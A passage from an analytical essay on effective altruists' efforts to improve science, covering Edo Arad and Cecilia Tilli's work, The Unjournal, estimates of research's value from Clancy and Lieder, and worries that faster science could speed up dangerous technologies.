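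His diagnosis is also in some tension with his case for directing science, in which he had played down the loss when scientists work on topics that interest them less. He blamed the failure of his list partly on people's reluctance to work on other people's questions. Salaries and colleagues may overcome that reluctance, and his volunteers were unpaid. Still, the failed list was his closest experience of handing out research topics.

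Some of EA Israel's other work was closer to Arad's point that people are easier to steer before they have chosen a field. Its strategy included persuading Israeli researchers to consider impact when choosing topics, and by 2021 it had advised dozens of people on careers and thesis subjects. It did not report how many of them changed their plans.

### Tilli's map of what goes wrong

Arad and Cecilia Tilli were the two contacts for *EAs Improving Science*, an online group that held monthly meetups on how to make science more useful and whether this might be a top cause area. Tilli had a background in engineering and entrepreneurship, had run a small non-profit working against antibiotic resistance, and had worked for EA Sweden.

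In June 2021 Tilli published a map of the reasons research produces less value than it could. It came out of working sessions that some effective altruists began after an online conference. She wrote it and named Arad as one of five contributors. The map is a tree of causes with three main branches: researchers choose poor questions, their work is poor or unrepeatable, and good results go unused. Publishing, funding and academic culture contribute to all three.

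One chain of causes runs through the map like this:

1. Journals prefer new, positive and statistically significant results.
2. Researchers therefore submit fewer studies that found nothing, and journals print fewer of them. This is publication bias.
3. Someone reading the published work cannot see what others have already tried.
4. That person chooses a question that others have tested without success, and may repeat their mistakes.
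5. The new study adds little.

The 85% estimate counts an unpublished trial as wasted, and the chain adds the harm to whoever plans the next one. Journals may be a good place to intervene, since changing what they prefer could improve the later steps in the chain. But editors seldom reject such results, so changing journals would help only if researchers are withholding results because they expect rejection.

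Tilli did not try to rank the causes by size. She included some because many other people believed in them, though she doubted they were important. Donors can therefore use her map to see what might be wrong, but not to decide what to fix first.

A commenter found a circular argument in the branch on poor questions. Tilli had listed funders' priorities as a cause of bad choices, but the commenter asked who, if not the funder, decides what counts as valuable. Tilli agreed and shifted her criticism from funders' goals to how well they pursue them. A funder might want to improve public health but give its grants to fashionable fields that already have plenty of money. She added "Inefficient grant-giving" as an alternative heading. The new claim is easier to test but narrower, because a funder that efficiently pursues a trivial goal would no longer count as a problem.

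### Whether better peer review would help

Another commenter doubted that poor peer review of finished papers was one of the major causes, because the research is already over by then, and if the top journals became stricter, authors would publish much the same paper elsewhere. The commenter put more weight on poor methods and on the lack of review before a study begins. Registered Reports provide that earlier review.

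Arad thought this made sense but left out the main benefit. He expected better peer review to improve quality mostly by raising standards across a field, and only a little through its effect on rejected papers. Tilli agreed, and the commenter found the view reasonable.

The commenter was describing a weak paper that already exists, which a strict journal can only send elsewhere, while Arad was describing papers that people haven't written yet. If researchers know that a prestigious journal will check their methods properly, they have a reason to design their next study better. This works only if researchers care where they publish, which they generally do, and if reviewers can spot bad methods, which is less certain. Arad offered no evidence for the size of the effect and said he would love to see a much clearer analysis.

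### Why Tilli put direction first

Tilli published a second long post in December 2021, with a grant to explore metascience. Arad was one of four people who commented on the draft. Tilli argued that changing what scientists study is more pressing, and more neglected, than helping them study it better. She defined better science as science that does more to improve the lives of sentient beings, and she wanted more attention to the global poor and future people.

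She gave two reasons. She thought people could choose fields and questions much better, so extra work on quality might go into research that was not worth much anyway. She also thought the movement for reliable, open science already had momentum, so one more person would add less there. She guessed that reformers avoid the question of what to study because it forces them to argue about values, whereas almost everyone can agree that results should be repeatable.

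Her first reason applies equally in reverse, since a well-chosen question is wasted on a badly designed study. Her argument therefore depends mostly on neglectedness, which could also have led Arad to leave reliability to others. Neglectedness is a sensible reason to look into research direction, but it doesn't show that anyone can change it.

Tilli listed many possible projects, and three give a fair idea of the range:

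- Influence research policy. Someone could find out which institutions shape research agendas, trace how the wording of their plans turns into grants, and estimate what it would cost to change them. The European Union's Horizon programme alone had €95.5 billion to spend.
- Hold discussions about priorities. Organisers could invite groups of academics to debate what science should be for, and see how the conversation goes. The idea draws on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who wants a representative group of people to learn about the science and then help set its agenda.
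- Build a new kind of research survey. It would combine a readable review article with a regularly updated database of published, unpublished and continuing studies. Funders could then see real gaps, and researchers could avoid the repetition in the chain above.

Tilli was most enthusiastic about research policy. The public and the media pay it little attention, so she thought it might be fairly easy to influence. But policies that get little attention can still have determined defenders, and Tilli herself mentions patient groups that lobby for research on particular diseases.

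A commenter thought open debates about values would probably backfire, because the people who set research priorities do not share effective altruists' values. They might steer money towards causes that are already crowded, and this would be hard to undo. The commenter preferred separate campaigns for the global poor, future generations and animals. Tilli was unsure about the danger but agreed that targeted campaigns seemed less risky. She was also more doubtful than Arad about steering basic research, because she was not convinced that anyone can predict very well where discoveries will lead.

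### What became of the group and its projects

By December 2025 the web page for *EAs Improving Science* showed no upcoming events. Tilli had guessed in 2021 that she might be working on research policy in a few years, but she went to the Cooperative AI Foundation instead. Arad's forum page, under the name EdoArad, shows little more on the subject between April 2021 and March 2024. The closest item is a February 2022 request for examples of collaboration between effective altruists and academia.

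The Unjournal has lasted longer. Its founder, the economist David Reinstein, also contributed to Tilli's map, and when she published it he was already drafting a proposal to replace much of what journals do. Tilli was not convinced that publishing reform should be a priority, so the two pursued different work. Reinstein's contribution to the map does not make The Unjournal a product of the group.

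The Unjournal is a non-profit that pays experts to evaluate research and publishes their assessments, but doesn't publish the papers themselves. It chooses work largely for its potential global impact. In *The Unjournal*, Reinstein and Jintcharadze (2025) reported more than 55 completed sets of evaluations and a project on "pivotal questions". According to The Unjournal's *Previous updates*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $565,000 to keep it going until mid-2025. In an undated note, The Unjournal said it was approaching its last six months of funding and looking for more.

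The Unjournal's *Do authors update their papers after Unjournal evaluations?* (2026) reports that, of 57 sets of evaluations that staff tracked, 19 drew a response from the authors and 5 led to clear and substantial changes in the paper. In a funding application, The Unjournal estimated that managing each set cost $1,267. At that price, 57 sets cost about $72,000, or $14,400 for each paper that clearly improved, before general running costs.

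These numbers fit the commenter's view that reviewing a finished paper seldom changes it much, although authors may find The Unjournal easier to ignore than a journal that can reject them. They are not a test of Arad's reply, because higher standards in a field would show up in later papers by other people. The evaluations may also help readers and funders even when the authors change nothing. The Unjournal chooses papers for their potential impact, which gives researchers a small reason to work on important questions, though it evaluates a paper only after the researchers have chosen their question.

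## Whether improving science should rank as a top cause

Arad's "very likely" was about opportunities inside academia. Outsiders may be unable to change how academia works, so it doesn't follow that effective altruists should work on these opportunities ahead of malaria or factory farming. *EAs Improving Science* set out to discuss whether improving science might be a top cause. Arad does not seem to have published an answer or ranked improving science against other causes. Other people have made the fullest attempts to answer the question, usually starting with how much the world spends on research.

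### The argument from scale

In *Why scientific research is less effective in producing value than it could*, the map Arad contributed to, Tilli puts the world's research spending at $1.7 trillion a year, about 2% of everything the world produces. In her second post she compared this with the $46 billion that people had committed to effective altruism by 2021, for all causes together. That money is meant to last for years, and the world spends as much on research in about ten days. Tilli hoped that research funded by effective altruists would do more good per dollar than average, but thought that everyone else's research could easily matter as much or more.

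An invented example shows why the size of the budget is so tempting. Suppose a $10 million project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making all the world's research 0.1% more valuable for ten years. If research is worth exactly what it costs, the expected gain is:

$1.7 trillion × 0.001 × 10 × 0.001 = $17 million.

The project will almost certainly fail, but its expected return is greater than its cost. However, every number in the estimate after the first is a guess, and the result changes in proportion to each one.

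| Change to one guess | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| No change | $17 million |
| The chance of success is 1 in 10,000 | $1.7 million |
| The improvement lasts two years | $3.4 million |
| Research is worth five times its cost | $85 million |
| Research becomes 1% more valuable | $170 million |

Errors in the estimates also compound. If the estimates of the chance, size and duration of the improvement are each three times too high, the gain drops to about $630,000, and if they are each three times too low, it rises to $459 million. Few people could say whether a reform of science has a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, and in this example that difference alone determines whether the project is worth funding.

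The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar calculation about a drug that improves thinking. If it made each of the world's 10 million scientists 1% more effective, it would add about as much as 100,000 new scientists. A forum user who reposted his essay found metascience promising on scale alone, but objected that tools like this are hard to produce. That difficulty weakens any argument from scale. Tilli herself thought the research system was hard to change, and warned people to consider whether a project would be worth the high risk of failure.

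### Comparing research with other uses of money

A project also has to do more good than other charities could with the same money. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), Matt Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, uses the good done by giving a dollar to someone earning $50,000 a year as a common unit. His preferred estimate is that the average dollar spent on science does roughly 70 times as much good.

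The figure of 70 comes from comparing a dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone fairly well off. Clancy assumes that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. On that assumption, giving the dollar to someone who lives on about $714 a year would also do 70 times as much good. Average science spending is therefore roughly as good as giving cash to very poor people. That is impressive, but effective altruists usually look for charities that do more good than cash transfers.

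Improving science could do better than funding more of it. In the invented example, each dollar produces $1.70 worth of research, or about 119 times Clancy's benchmark if that research is as good as his average. This result still depends on the guesses in the table.

Falk Lieder, a psychologist, asked a narrower question: should a funder with good charities to support spend some of its money looking for better ones? In July 2022 Lieder, Joel McGuire and Emily Corwin-Renner published a simple rule. A funder has m dollars, and research costing c dollars has a probability p of finding something n times as effective as the best existing option. The research is worth funding if:

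p × (n − 1) > c ÷ (m − c).

The left side is the expected improvement for each dollar the funder has left, and the right side is the cost of the research as a share of those dollars. For a funder with $1 billion, a $1 million project roughly breaks even with only a 1% chance of finding something 10% better. Big funders can accept a low chance of success because they can apply any improvement to more money.

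The three then simulated a range of cases, and the results depended heavily on how much new interventions vary in cost-effectiveness. In one set of cases, new interventions were on average 25% less cost-effective than the best existing one. With a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about one in ten beat the existing option, and paying for research did 2.4 times as much good per dollar as putting everything into that option. With half that standard deviation, fewer than one in a hundred beat it, and research did only a tenth as much good. The average over all their cases was 3.2 times, but that figure depends partly on which cases they chose.

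A month later, Lieder and McGuire ran more than 300 million simulations to work out how to divide the money for a cause. For causes with at least $100 million, they recommended initially spending at least 52% on research and then lowering that share, so that research receives about 29% of the total spent over time. By their count, GiveWell, which recommends charities, had put 1.6% of its grants into projects with a research component, and Open Philanthropy about 25%.

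A commenter objected that the best current interventions are extreme outliers, so the average new intervention may be much less than half as good as they are. Lieder agreed that historical data should replace the assumption. Another commenter also found the most optimistic cases unlikely, but thought the broad finding that there is too little research would hold without them. In 2023 Lieder turned to forecasting the value of individual projects, and reported surprisingly accurate predictions for one in behavioural science. The test was limited because it covered a single project that was already complete.

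These estimates support Arad's more modest proposal, to find and fund good projects. *Why Effective Altruists Should Put a Higher Priority on Funding Academic Research* makes the related argument that although large funders such as the Gates Foundation pay for a steady stream of studies, there is no clear reason to expect them to choose the ones effective altruists most need. Neither argument shows that anyone can improve how the other $1.7 trillion is spent.

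*Science policy as a possible EA cause area* does argue for changing the whole system. It cites as problems expensive journals, unstable careers, and scientists having to teach, manage and review as well as do research. Tilli replied in the comments that lower journal fees might not change which science people do. She liked the idea of letting scientists specialise, but wasn't sure it would lead them to more important questions or better work. Showing that scientists dislike parts of their jobs therefore doesn't yet show that improving science should be a top cause.

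### When progress does harm

All these calculations treat more valuable or more productive research as good for the world, and Arad mostly does too. His October post opens by crediting basic science with raising welfare, and it touches on the alternative only when he writes that effective altruists' research may show "what kinds of technological advances would be better."

Linch, a colleague of David Reinstein, raised the problem in a comment on Tilli's map. He was enthusiastic about metascience and, after less than ten hours' thought, found it plausible that organising research better could be worth anywhere from tens of billions to trillions of dollars. But he said effective altruists would also have to ask whether money for research would do more good elsewhere, and whether science was making the right kind of progress. The second question concerns differential progress, the idea that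 beneficial technologies should arrive before dangerous ones. Linch noted that both the map and his comment assumed that progress was good, and called his own overall view on that "deeply confused".

Tilli answered that people would need a much clearer view of the field, its problems and its potential before they could make either comparison meaningfully. Her critic, the forum member MichaelA, had already written about which kinds of research deserve money. *Should marginal longtermist donations support fundamental or intervention research?* (MichaelA, 2020) contrasts comparing particular interventions with looking for considerations that could overturn a whole plan. He doubted that more maps like Tilli's were the best way to compare causes. He also thought that improving science was unusually prone to successes that turn out to be very harmful because they speed up the wrong technologies.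 He added that this might sound harsher than he meant, and that the map was useful for choosing between projects within metascience.

MichaelA's argument is stronger, because someone could have a complete list of what slows research down and still not know whether speeding it up is a good idea. Tilli's point still matters for particular reforms, because judging whether a reform helps dangerous work requires knowing which fields it would affect.

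Clancy has since tried to quantify the danger by asking whether the world would be better off if science stopped for a year. He assumes that science will eventually let small groups engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones, and that everyone will then face an extra risk of death each year. The pause would delay that danger by a year but also give up a year of progress.

His simplest version imagines a parent who wants a child and a grandchild to do well. A year of science raises later incomes by 0.25%, which he counts as making a life 0.125% better. It also lengthens lives, which he counts as another 0.261%. Research takes so long to pay off that only the grandchild gets these benefits. But if the child dies young, the grandchild is never born, so the extra risk threatens two lives. If d is the extra yearly chance of death, science breaks even when:

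2 × d = 0.125% + 0.261%, so d is about 0.19%.

Clancy's preferred, more detailed model gives a break-even level of 0.12%. He compares this with forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people debated threats to humanity. Half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and half were subject experts. He derives an extra risk of between 0.002% and 0.04% a year from their answers, with the experts at the high end. Even the experts' figure is only a third of the break-even level, so faster science looks worthwhile.

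The risk of extinction can change the conclusion, because the loss would include everyone who might have lived later. Clancy estimates that the experts put the yearly risk of extinction 140 times higher than the superforecasters did. With the experts' figures, faster science does more harm than good in one version of his model if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Many people who care about future generations would value it far more than that. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more to change the conclusion.

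Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. It is hard to be confident either way, since only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity and the tournament took place in 2022. AI systems have become far more capable since then, and Clancy himself thinks AI is probably making it easier to do the biological work such a weapon would need.

Clancy's main model compares more science with less and assumes that additional science is about as valuable as the average, whereas Arad wanted to change which science gets done. A funder who chooses between projects can favour vaccines over techniques that make viruses easier to engineer, so steering could partly answer MichaelA's worry, which a general speed-up could not. Clancy quotes an objection from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques are too entangled for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs."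 Von Neumann expected any such separation to break down within a decade. Clancy replies that a head start of several years could be quite valuable today, especially if AI soon helps to produce defences.

### Steering by the wrong values

Steering science also requires someone to decide what counts as beneficial. Tilli had suggested open discussions about what science is for, but one commenter expected these to backfire because researchers might, for example, concentrate on unequal outcomes between ethnic groups and between the sexes in rich English-speaking democracies. The commenter considered that area crowded and intractable. Others would dispute that judgement, which supports the commenter's point that open debate does not guarantee the result effective altruists want.

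Tilli had already mentioned a milder danger, that people would reduce complicated questions to arguments on Twitter and make science policy more political. She still guessed that discussion would help on balance, because she thought few researchers would openly disregard poor people or future generations. Neither of them offered evidence about how such debates turn out.

The earlier example shows how much this matters. Suppose that, if the $10 million project succeeds in changing science, there is a 60% chance that the change makes research 0.1% more valuable and a 40% chance that it makes it 0.1% less valuable. The expected gain is then:

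$17 million × (0.6 − 0.4) = $3.4 million.

The project now loses money on average. Its backers would need to be about 79% sure that the change was for the better to expect to break even. The same calculation applies if the harm comes from dangerous technology instead of bad priorities. Tilli also warned that a successful change to the research system might be irreversible, in which case a mistake could last much longer than the ten years assumed here.

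### Arad's later priorities

In late 2026, Arad writes on his forum profile that he prioritises animal welfare and donates through the Animal Welfare Fund. He is earning to give, which means working in order to donate, at a technology company. He also sits on the boards of EA Israel and of ALTER, an Israeli non-profit concerned with humanity's long-term future. He doesn't connect his choice of cause with his writing on science, and the choice doesn't show that he has rejected metascience, since he could believe that science is badly directed and still think his own donations do more good for animals.

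In a more recent, undated comment on how useful it is to compare causes, he suspected that most donors, even among effective altruists, are much less open to switching causes than Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple who fund Open Philanthropy. The value of different kinds of prioritisation research therefore depends on what new donors care about and what they are willing to reconsider. He still wanted researchers to be ready for donors who could change their minds on basic questions.

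Some donors do want help choosing between causes. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities (2026), a research group, launched a fund that divides donations among global health and development, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Improving science isn't a separate category, though a project to improve it could presumably qualify under one of the three. Donors who have already settled on medical research wouldn't change their giving even if someone proved that animal welfare comes first. A ranking of medical research projects could be more useful to them, but Arad said in 2020 that this kind of systematic comparison was still very far off.
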